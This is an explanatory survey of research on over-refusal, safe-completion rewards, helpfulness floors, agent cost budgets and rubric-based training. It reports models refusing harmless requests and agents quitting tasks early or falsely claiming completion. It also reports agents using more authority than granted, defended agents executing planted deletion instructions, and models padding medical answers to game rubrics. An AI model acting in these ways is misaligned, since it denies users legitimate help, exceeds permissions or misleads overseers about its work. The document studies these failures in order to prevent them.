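How a benchmark treats partial answers also affects the result. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's three labels (direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal as failures. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a newer dataset, FalseReject, and counts "safe partial compliance" as a success. A reply that gives general advice instead of the requested steps could therefore fail the first test and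 pass the second.

*UpSafe°C* (2025) reports partial refusals separately on the hard subset of OR-Bench:

| Model | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% |
| UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

UpSafe°C looks much better than ordinary fine-tuning if we count only full refusals, but the two are nearly the same if we count only full answers. These percentages don't measure whether the partial refusals were useful.

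Lenient judges can also miss replies that only seem to comply, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) calls pseudo-compliance. The paper uses a judge prompt with stricter criteria for false refusals. Judgments made with this prompt agreed with human ratings better than those from the paper's ordinary safety judge or a widely used classifier.

A low refusal rate on harmless prompts does not necessarily mean that a model is unsafe. *OR-Bench* found that safer models tended to over-refuse more, but a later audit, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), found almost no relation between over-refusal and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The findings may differ because resisting an attack differs from refusing a plainly harmful request. Either way, developers have to measure harm and over-refusal separately.

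### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to "refusal triggers", the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. For example, one prompt asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Because training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, the model also learns to associate refusing with "Can you help me" and with making a video.

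To test this, they used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training prompts and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned prompts before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When training gave most of the weight to ordinary harmless examples, the model still refused 71.4%. It refused only 45.4% of versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to resemble the harmful prompts much less, which supports the idea that the resemblance matters.

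Their remedy is to train the model to answer the cleaned prompts. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset:

| Uncensored Llama 3 after fine-tuning | Before | With Alpaca examples | With cleaned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, general requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused, OR-Bench hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
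| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The cleaned prompts prevented many needless refusals, but the model answered more harmful requests than it did with the Alpaca examples. The paper says that its method brings refusals below the level before training, but in this experiment refusals rose on all five harmless test sets. Some increase is understandable, since an uncensored model refuses very little before training. The researchers detected refusals by keywords, which can miss pseudo-compliance.

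In another of their experiments, which used reinforcement learning with the Alpaca examples, refusals on Koala rose only from 5.0% to 6.7%, and the model still refused no mathematics problems. On the OR-Bench hard subset, however, refusals rose from 16.8% to 98.5%. This increase would hardly have shown up in a floor measured on ordinary requests, so the prompts used to measure the floor have to include harmless ones that resemble the harmful training data.

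*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains the same problem through gradients, the directions in which training examples push a model's parameters. Refusals are repetitive, so harmful examples push in similar directions and their effects add up. The combined push makes the model favor refusal over the correct answer on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers also plotted the model's internal representations of prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts and the harmless prompts that resemble them were distinguishable at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. These plots compress the representations heavily, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model can no longer distinguish the two.

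Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes those components from the updates on harmless lookalikes:

$$\tilde g = g - Pg$$

Here g is the gradient for a lookalike prompt paired with its correct answer, and P projects it onto those ten directions. Another loss term pushes apart the representations of harmful prompts and lookalikes. The training set had 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes.

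Llama-2-7B-Chat originally answered 26.5% of test prompts from the OR-Bench hard subset. Ordinary fine-tuning on similarly constructed data raised this to 66.0%, and GOAL raised it to 77.0%. The score on JailbreakBench, a safety test, stayed at 96%. On OKTest, which supplied no training prompts, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share answered from 76.0% to 92.3%, and GOAL raised it to 97.0%. Most of this model's improvement therefore came from the data. On Gemma-7B, however, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the OR-Bench share from 62.3% to 58.1%, while GOAL raised it to 70.1%. These are old models, so newer ones may benefit less.

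Neither remedy sets a minimum level of help. They make over-refusal less likely, but they don't respond during training if it increases anyway.

### A direct test of a helpfulness floor

Latham and Moharrami maximised a safety score subject to a floor on helpfulness. They used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, in which each example has a prompt, two stored responses, and labels for which response is safer and which is more helpful. They fitted one scoring model for safety and another for helpfulness on about 74,000 training examples. Each model was a linear function of a numerical representation of the text.

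The policy chose only between the two stored responses. Its starting probabilities were based on how likely Alpaca-7B was to write each one. These were then adjusted with the earlier formula for the best policy under a floor, with the safety score in place of −c and β set to 0.3.

For example, suppose a full answer and a refusal start out equally likely. If the answer scores 0.3 lower on safety and 0.6 higher on helpfulness, the policy gives the full answer 27% of the time at λ = 0 and 73% of the time at λ = 1.

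The researchers set the helpfulness floor at −0.6473, which is 70% of the way from the starting policy's mean helpfulness to the highest mean the stored responses allowed. They started λ at zero, updated it 1,000 times and used its average for the final policy.

| Mean score | Training prompts, before | Training prompts, after | Test prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (floor −0.6473) | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
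| Safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |

Helpfulness was 0.0006 below the floor on the training prompts and above it on about 7,000 test prompts. Safety also improved, which was possible because the starting policy hadn't been optimised for either score. The paper doesn't report a policy trained for safety without the floor, so we can't tell how much safer the policy would have been without it.

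The experiment shows that a multiplier can hold a learned helpfulness score at a chosen level on real preference data, but not that a language model would learn to give safer and more helpful answers. If the stored responses to a would-be thief are a working plan and a bare refusal, the policy can only change how often it picks each, and can't write a response that declines and suggests something useful. The same scoring models also guided the policy and produced the results, and no human checked the selected responses.

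The helpfulness floor also applied to the average over all prompts, including harmful ones. If raters ignored safety when they judged helpfulness, as they did for the earlier BeaverTails data, a response that gave a thief a working plan would help the model meet the floor.

Latham and Moharrami also describe a more cautious version that raises the floor by an upper estimate of the error in the helpfulness score. Under the paper's assumptions, true mean helpfulness then stays above the original floor with high probability. They didn't use this version on PKU-SafeRLHF.

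### Safe-completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards models for help that stops short of a full answer. Yuan and colleagues developed it because models trained to refuse were too sensitive to how a request was worded. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave detailed calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request sounded technical, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

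Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example responses of three kinds: a direct answer to a harmless request, high-level guidance when details would be risky, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives when no safe answer is possible. In the second, reinforcement learning scores each response for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

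A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets an intermediate score. A response gets a high helpfulness score if it helps the user well either directly, by doing what they asked, or indirectly, by supporting their wider goals with alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

These invented scores show what the reward does when somebody asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry:

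| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment list and step-by-step method | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Overview of the method and how owners can prevent it | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

A score for safety alone would rate the last three responses equally. The product favors the overview, and a bare refusal earns almost nothing.

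OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to fit this approach. The test is now whether a response would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of common car-theft methods. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should still refuse politely, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A reasoning model graded every response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones.

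The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring scale. A bare refusal gets 1, safety education gets 2 and suitable alternatives get at least 3, so a model that adds advice to its refusals will score higher. But human reviewers who compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

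GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was also safer than o3, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence that the method works.

The reward encourages helpfulness but sets no minimum for it. Suppose the safety scorer penalizes the word "kill" too heavily and gives a full answer to the driver's question a safety score of 0.5. Multiplying that by the answer's helpfulness score of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.45. A refusal that refers the driver to the manual might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.50. Training then favors the refusal, and the reward function stays the same however many drivers get refusals.

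A floor on helpfulness for benign prompts would add λh to each reward. The reward would then be 0.45 + 0.9λ for the answer and 0.50 + 0.5λ for the refusal, so training would favor the answer once λ passed 0.125. The floor should count only direct help. Otherwise, a model could meet it by politely referring people to other sources when it could have answered.

### Which requests the floor should cover

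These methods imply different answers about where help is required. Latham and Moharrami average helpfulness over every prompt. *Every Sample Counts* protects only safe prompts. Safe-completion training rewards some form of help on unsafe prompts too, though without a floor. Three requests show how the choices differ as floors:

| Floor applies to | Benign: "How do I kill the engine if the start button fails?" | Ambiguous: "How do thieves steal cars with keyless entry?" | Harmful: "How can I steal my neighbour's car tonight?" |
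|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, direct help | Favors the answer | Favors a detailed method | Favors a working plan |
| Benign prompts only | Favors the answer | Gives no protection if the prompt isn't labelled benign | Allows a bare refusal |
| All prompts, with safe partial help counted | Favors the answer | Favors an overview with advice for owners | Favors a refusal with a lawful alternative |

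A floor on average direct help across all prompts can require harm. If the three requests are equally common and refusing the thief counts as zero, perfect answers to the other two give a mean of 0.67, so the model can't meet a floor of 0.70 without helping the thief. With a lower floor, a strict harm limit could keep the model from helping the thief, but the model could still refuse the driver and meet the floor through its score on the remaining request.

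Limiting the floor to benign prompts avoids this conflict but makes the floor depend on accurate labels. The classifier that Yuan and colleagues used to grade intent leaned towards caution and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. With a similar classifier, the floor would not protect users who send such prompts.

Counting safe partial help as helpful is the best way to handle ambiguous requests, and models can often provide such help already. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics, which eliminated the refusal in 263 cases. However, partial help is hard to score. A lenient judge may count a lecture about car theft as safe help even if it tells the car's owner nothing useful.

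A sensible design would set a separate helpfulness floor for each type of prompt. Benign prompts, including those that resemble harmful ones, should have a high floor on direct help. Ambiguous prompts should have a lower floor that credits only safe responses. Clearly harmful prompts don't need a floor, because a plain refusal is acceptable, but the reward can still favor a refusal that offers a useful alternative. People should check a sample of the classifier's prompt labels, especially for harmless prompts labeled harmful.

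### Why agents need a different measure

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that scoring agents on whether they refuse or comply is a mistake. Withholding harmful text prevents harm because the text is harmful whoever asked for it, but whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user authorised. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete one old report, and the agent uses a tool with access to the whole account. Under this scoring, the agent gets full marks for complying with a benign request, even though it used far more authority than the user gave it.

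They propose three separate measures: competence (doing what the user intended), restraint (staying within the authority granted) and resistance (ignoring instructions planted by an attacker). An unnecessary refusal fails on competence, and using the account-wide tool fails on restraint. Li and Zhao want a system outside the model to check each action against the user's permissions before it runs.

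They base their case on three earlier studies. In one, models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of benign tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. A defended model also carried out planted requests to delete an account 78% of the time when the requests lacked the usual warning signs, while the original model refused the request in the example described. In another study, models without such training often chose tools with more authority than the task needed.

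These results are good evidence against judging agents by refusals alone. Li and Zhao go too far in arguing that training can't make actions safe because the model's input lacks the user's permissions. A developer can put those permissions in the prompt and train the model to follow them. An outside check is still useful because a trained model will sometimes fail to follow its instructions. But the check can only block actions, so an agent that does nothing will always pass. Competence therefore needs its own floor, based on whether the agent finishes permitted tasks.

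## Cost budgets for tool-using agents and stopping too early

An agent takes many actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, and each action adds to the cost. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents with one score per run, applied equally to every token the agent wrote. If an agent investigates a problem well and then quits one step short of the solution, this training makes both the good investigation and the quitting less likely.

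An agent can also choose to end its run at any turn. In AppWorld, the researchers' main test, an agent carries out everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps, and it ends the run by calling a function for completing the task. When every turn adds to the cost, the agent can stop the total from rising only by ending the run. Cost pressure can therefore make an agent abandon whole parts of a task, whereas a length limit on a single answer removes text.

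### Four ways a run can end

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a date parser that fails some of its tests, and allows it 20 tool calls.

| Ending | Example |
|---|---|
| Task done | The agent fixes the parser, and all the tests pass |
| Justified stop | With two calls left, the agent traces the fault to a library that would take many calls to replace, and reports this |
| Premature termination | With 12 calls left, the agent names a likely cause and stops, although it could have fixed the parser |
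| False claim of completion | The agent reports that it has fixed the parser, but the tests still fail |

A justified stop doesn't give the user a working parser, but it saves money and leaves an accurate account of the problem. An agent can also stop early and call the work finished. It makes sense to count this as a false claim, because the user doesn't know anything is missing.

A reward based only on success gives 1 for a finished task and 0 for the other three endings. If the developers subtract the cost, an agent that is likely to fail does best by quitting at once. It gets the same reward whether or not it admits the failure.

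False claims are easy to count if developers have a reliable test of the result. Stopping too early is harder to identify because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had continued. Developers can find out by resuming a sample of stopped runs with their remaining budget.

### A success floor when every call costs

Suppose success is worth 1, each tool call costs 0.08, and the chance of success depends on the number of calls as follows:

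| Calls | Chance of success | Success minus cost | Same, with a multiplier of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 1.28 |

An agent that maximises success minus cost stops after three tool calls, because a fourth would raise the chance of success by 0.07 and the cost by 0.08. It fails on a quarter of tasks, and three more calls would have solved about half of those. The agent stops too early on these tasks even though training worked as designed.

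Now suppose the developers add a floor of 0.85 on the success rate. Success already has a weight of 1 in the objective, so a multiplier λ raises its total weight to 1 + λ. A fourth call becomes worthwhile once λ passes 0.14, but four calls succeed only 82% of the time, so λ keeps rising. At λ = 1, a fifth call adds 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, which is exactly what it costs. Above that value, the agent would always make five calls and exceed the floor, and λ would fall again. The multiplier therefore settles at 1, and the best policy makes four calls in a quarter of runs and five in the rest:

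$$0.25 \times 0.82 + 0.75 \times 0.86 = 0.85$$

The agent now makes 4.75 calls on average instead of three. But the policy meets the floor only on average. It makes five calls for three quarters of users and four for the rest, whose chance of success is 0.82. To give every user a chance of at least 0.85, the agent would need to make five calls every time.

The multiplier rises quickly with the floor. At a floor of 0.87, it would be 3, because a sixth call adds only 0.02. A floor of 0.90 cannot be met within six calls.

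### When the agent can check its work

These policies fix the number of calls in advance. Suppose instead that the agent can tell after each call whether it has solved the task, at no extra cost, and stops as soon as it has. Every run needs a first call, 60% need a second, 38% a third, and so on. With a limit of six, the average number of calls is

$$1 + 0.60 + 0.38 + 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 2.55$$

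The success rate is 0.88, so this agent exceeds the floor with fewer calls than the one that always stopped after three. It also doesn't need a multiplier, because the sixth call is worth making without one. The agent makes that call only in the 14% of runs that are still unsolved, and it solves one in seven of those, a 0.14 chance of success that exceeds the call's cost of 0.08. Real checks have a cost, but even if each cost as much as a call, a limit of five calls would give a success rate of 0.86 for about the same total cost as the policy with the floor.

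An unreliable check has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent always reports success, and the developers' grader wrongly accepts half of the failures. The measured success rate reaches 0.85 when the true rate is 0.70, and the agent needs about 2.6 calls on average to get there. Before adding a floor, developers should therefore check that the agent can test its work and that the grader can detect false claims.

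### Training for budgets that change from task to task

Lamb and colleagues trained agents to stay within a budget the user states, so the constraint is on cost. The budget limits steps, calls to the apps or tokens, and the agent receives a message after every turn with the amount left. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. They trained a separate policy for each combination of model, environment and resource, using six budgets for each policy. For the larger model on AppWorld, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

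The researchers compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. Two of them use multipliers and come from this problem:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(C > b) \le 0.05 \;\text{ for each budget } b$$

Here R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and C is the amount spent. The constraint limits how often the agent overspends, so low spending on some runs can't offset overspending on others. Each budget has its own multiplier, so good compliance at generous budgets can't offset overspending at tight ones. Within one budget, the agent can still overspend on hard tasks if it rarely does so on easy ones.

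The simpler of the two rewards, Rate, subtracts the current penalty from any run that exceeds its budget. Dual subtracts the same penalty plus up to 0.5 more, depending on the size of the excess. This helps when every run in a group exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 steps and two failed runs take 12 and 18. Rate penalizes both equally, so training doesn't favor either. Dual subtracts a further 0.1 from the 12-step run and 0.4 from the 18-step run, so training favors the shorter one.

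The next table compares five of the ten rewards. All five give 1 for success within the budget and 0 for failure within it. The last column shows how far each reward's share of tasks solved within budget fell below the best share among the ten, averaged over all budgets and settings.

| Reward | Success over budget | Failure over budget | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | Run ends at the budget | Run ends at the budget | 7.56 |
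| Gate | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Dual | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 2.92 |

Gate-Neg can encourage agents to stop too early. An agent that quits within its budget gets 0, while one that continues gets 1 if it succeeds within the budget and −1 if it overspends. Quitting is therefore better whenever overspending is more likely than success within the budget, even if the chance of success is 40%. In the experiments, agents under Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often but solved fewer tasks than those under Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made agents hesitant near the limit. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the rates of budget compliance and task success don't show whether agents quit early or failed within the budget for other reasons.

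Rate and Dual avoid this problem by capping the penalty for exceeding the budget, so a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. Because of the cap, the researchers don't claim that agents meet the 5% limit, and they recommend a hard cutoff where the budget is strict.

Telling an untrained agent its budget didn't work well. With a 36-step budget, the larger model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training with the better rewards raised success within budget, and the gains carried over to budgets the agents hadn't trained on and to ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. The agents also learned to do more in each step. The larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step with a 10-step budget, compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 with a 32-step budget. A version trained only for success made about one call per step whatever its budget.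 Putting several calls in one step saves steps without leaving out work.

The ranking of the rewards is less certain. Most comparisons rest on one training run for each reward and setting, and results for one of the weaker methods differed by about ten points between random seeds at intermediate budgets. The gap between Dual and Gate is therefore weak evidence that either is better. The difference between Gate and Trunc is larger, and a plausible explanation is that agents trained with Gate can go over budget during training and learn from the failed attempts what to avoid.

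None of these rewards includes a floor on success. More spending generally brought more success, so a user who sets a tight budget has to accept whatever success rate it allows. Developers could give each budget its own floor and multiplier, but the thresholds would have to differ. In the calls example, an agent limited to three calls can't succeed more than 75% of the time, so a floor of 85% would make sense only for larger budgets.

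### Separate prices for separate resources

An agent may have to limit several resources at once. In *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025), three cooperating agents answer questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which actor appeared in which film. One agent adds and removes connections in a small working graph, another follows paths through it, and the third selects the text that a language model will read. Each agent can choose to stop, and the run ends when all three have stopped or a budget has run out.

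Cost is again the constrained side. Training maximises accuracy with separate limits on the average number of edits to the graph, steps and selected tokens. At each step, the agents receive

$$r - \lambda_{\text{edge}}\,c_{\text{edge}} - \lambda_{\text{lat}}\,c_{\text{lat}} - \lambda_{\text{tok}}\,c_{\text{tok}}$$

where r is the reward for accuracy and each c is the amount of one resource used. Separate multipliers let training raise the price of steps without making text more expensive. With a single multiplier, an agent that overspent on steps would also face pressure to read less, although reading may not have been the problem.

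CLAUSE answered 71.7% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, compared with 68.7% for the best competing system. It also took less time than that system. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, the researchers tested what the multipliers contributed:

| Version | Accuracy | Relative latency | Relative graph size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive multipliers | 87.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
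| Fixed multipliers | 84.6% | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| No multipliers | 85.0% | 1.08 | 1.28 |

The adaptive version was best on all three measures, but in a separate test of the constraints, the agents met their limits at a rate of only 0.34, compared with 0.12 without multipliers. The average latency cost was 0.738 against a limit of 0.7. The adaptive multiplier had reached only 0.004. If a correct answer earns about 1, the penalty for all the agents' steps was about 0.003, too little to change many decisions. Training may have ended before the multiplier had risen far enough. CLAUSE can also enforce hard limits when it runs, and developers who need reliable costs should use them.

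### A router with an accuracy floor

Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru (2026) put the constraint on quality instead. In *PROTEUS*, they trained a router, a small model that decides which of several language models should answer each query. The router minimises cost while keeping mean accuracy at or above a target τ. The operator can change τ at any time, so a company could set it at 0.85 for its basic service and 0.91 for its premium one. The router makes only one decision per query, so it can't stop too early, but it shows how a quality floor works when cost is the objective.

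During training, the router receives τ and the current multiplier as inputs and learns to choose better models when the target is high. After training, the multiplier stays at 1 and only τ varies.

| | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models to choose from | 11 | 14 |
| Accuracy at the lowest targets | 88.8% (targets of 85–87%) | 92.3% (85–88%) |
| Accuracy at the highest targets | 91.3% (89–91%) | 96.0% (92–95%) |
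| Cost per 1,000 queries, lowest to highest targets | $0.20 to $0.50 | $0.30 to $1.69 |
| Floors met with fixed targets | 100% | 100% |
| Floors met with changing targets | 77% | 82–86% |

The router met every fixed target on both benchmarks, but it did worse when the target changed during a session. Some of those changing targets were impossible on RouterBench, because they went as high as 95% and a perfect router would reach only 91.4%. On SPROUT a perfect router would reach 98.6%, so the misses there must have another cause.

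With low targets, the router was several points more accurate than required. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as a deliberate safety margin. It also means the router wasn't minimising cost, which would have brought accuracy down to the floor.

The multiplier may contribute little, because the reward also contains fixed weights that depend on the target. At the lowest target, cost counts about seven times as much as accuracy, and at the highest the weights are reversed. Removing the multiplier lowered accuracy by only 0.27 points on RouterBench and 0.53 on SPROUT. Because the multiplier no longer adapts after training, an operator would have to keep checking a sample of answers and retrain the router when accuracy fell.

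### Whether agents know what they can afford

To be justified in stopping early, an agent must recognise that its budget won't be enough. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. The researchers first recorded each agent working without a budget limit. They then replayed the run up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. It could give a range or declare the task impossible within the budget. The researchers knew the right answer from the rest of the recording.

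All five models gave overly optimistic estimates. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Agents that were good at a task didn't always estimate its remaining cost well. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 75.8%, but its estimated ranges contained the true remaining cost only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, but its ranges contained the true remaining cost 36.5% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will decide better when to stop.

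Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model declared the task impossible:

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 46% | 4.9% |
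| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 37% | 2.2% |

The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Each lost success is a run stopped too early, so the experiment measures both the benefit of justified stops and the harm of mistaken ones. Saving half the tokens on failed runs for a loss of two or three points is attractive for many uses, but not when a failed task has serious consequences for the user.

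The savings look large for models that recognise failure so late, partly because the rule stops a run at the first alarm. A model that raises an alarm at 10% of turns, independently each time, will stop 65% of runs within ten turns. False alarms are also more likely to end a successful run when it is long. The percentages in the last column are per estimate, and at 2.2%, ten independent estimates would stop 20% of successful runs. The actual losses were much smaller, so false alarms were probably concentrated in a few runs. Developers could reduce these losses further by waiting for two alarms in a row.

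These results come from recorded runs, and a live agent would also have to use tokens on an estimate at every turn. The savings were largest for the warehouse and software repair tasks and close to zero for the search questions, where runs were short.

Training can improve the estimates. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged feasibility in the box-pushing puzzles correctly 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% after learning from examples. Predicting the remaining cost was harder, and after further reinforcement learning the model's predicted ranges contained the true value only 47% of the time. The skill also transferred poorly, and models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another.

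Reinforcement learning without the initial examples failed completely. The model either answered in an invalid format or declared every task impossible. An agent that acted on such estimates would abandon every task immediately and save the most tokens, which is a good reason to measure false alarms separately from savings.

Other systems manage the budget in software around the model. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), Lamb and colleagues describe a tree search that explores several lines of reasoning while plenty of budget remains and concentrates on the most promising ones as the budget runs out. This can use a budget more efficiently, but it doesn't set a minimum success rate.

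### Agents that explore too little

A successful run can still leave out useful work. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, gave agents tasks in 30 text-based game worlds and then tested what they had learned about each world, such as where objects were and which key opened which lock. GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks but answered only 50.2% of the questions correctly. It scored 35.9% on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent can learn only by trying to open it.

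The researchers conclude that agents rarely explore unless a task requires it, but their scoring makes it hard to tell whether this is true. If an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the correct response to a question about it is that the question can't be answered. A low score can therefore come from poor memory or guessing as well as from too little exploration, and an agent that has seen very little can score well by responding that it can't answer. Qwen3-32B completed only 34.4% of the tasks yet scored 58.6% on the questions.

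The agents in this study weren't specifically trained to save calls. A penalty for each call would probably reduce exploration further, because exploring uses calls now and may help only in a later task. A success floor on individual tasks wouldn't prevent this. If users expect an agent to keep working in the same codebase or office system, developers should measure success over a series of related tasks, so that what the agent learns in one can raise its score in the next.

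### Setting a budget and a floor together

Developers who set both a budget and a success floor have to decide how to count tasks that no agent could finish within the budget. Suppose one task in ten is like this and the rest follow the original table of calls. Even with six calls per task, overall success can't exceed 0.9 × 0.88, or about 0.79. With a floor of 0.85, the multiplier would keep rising, and the agent would learn to use all its calls on hopeless tasks. It would also gain more from a false claim that got past the grader. The floor should therefore cover only tasks that a reference agent has completed within the same budget at least once.

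For the remaining tasks, the reward can include some credit for an honest stop, but too much credit would encourage the agent to give up. Suppose the agent that can check its own work has one call left, with a one-in-seven chance of success. If the credit for an honest stop is 0.5, the call adds 0.07 to the expected reward, which is less than the 0.08 penalty for making it, so the agent stops. If the credit is 0.2, the call adds 0.11, so the agent makes it.

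An agent should receive a lower reward for falsely claiming success than for admitting failure. If a false claim earns −1, a true one earns 1 and stopping with an honest admission of failure earns 0.2, an agent that can't check its work does better to claim success only when it is more than 60% likely to be right. This works only if the grader catches false claims. For a coding agent, the grader should run tests that the agent can't edit, instead of asking another model whether the final report sounds convincing.

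## How models meet completeness and effort measures without giving better help

Under optimization pressure, training favors the output that passes the measure with the least effort, so a floor protects only what the measure captures. Completeness is especially easy to fake because no program can test whether an explanation leaves anything out. Developers usually score it with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks. Suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight for an hour and their left arm aches. A rubric might require the response to mention a heart attack, name the hospital tests and list risk factors. A response can do all three in a few lines and still leave the user unsure whether to call an ambulance.

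| Way of passing | Example | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Naming without analysis | The response mentions an ECG but not what it would show | Whether the user can use the information |
| Burying the key advice | "Call an ambulance" comes after six paragraphs on causes | Order and emphasis |
| Padding | The response adds diet tips that the user didn't ask for | Relevance |
| Declaring success | The response ends by claiming that it meets every requirement | Whether the claim is true |
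| Idle effort | An agent reads one file five times to reach a minimum number of calls | Whether the work changed the result |

### Higher coverage, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how far a rubric score can diverge from answer quality. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on medical questions. Each question had a rubric of about 30 criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria that a judge model marked as met.

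The researchers tested the model on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, and scored it for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses criteria written for each conversation, much like the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

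Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. One required that the advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracted the user. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5.

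The size of the drop is uncertain because a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the scoring. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it was only 0.45, compared with the average physician's 0.57. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a drop of 8.2 points instead of 28.1. The direction is more certain because two judges that saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons with a clear winner.

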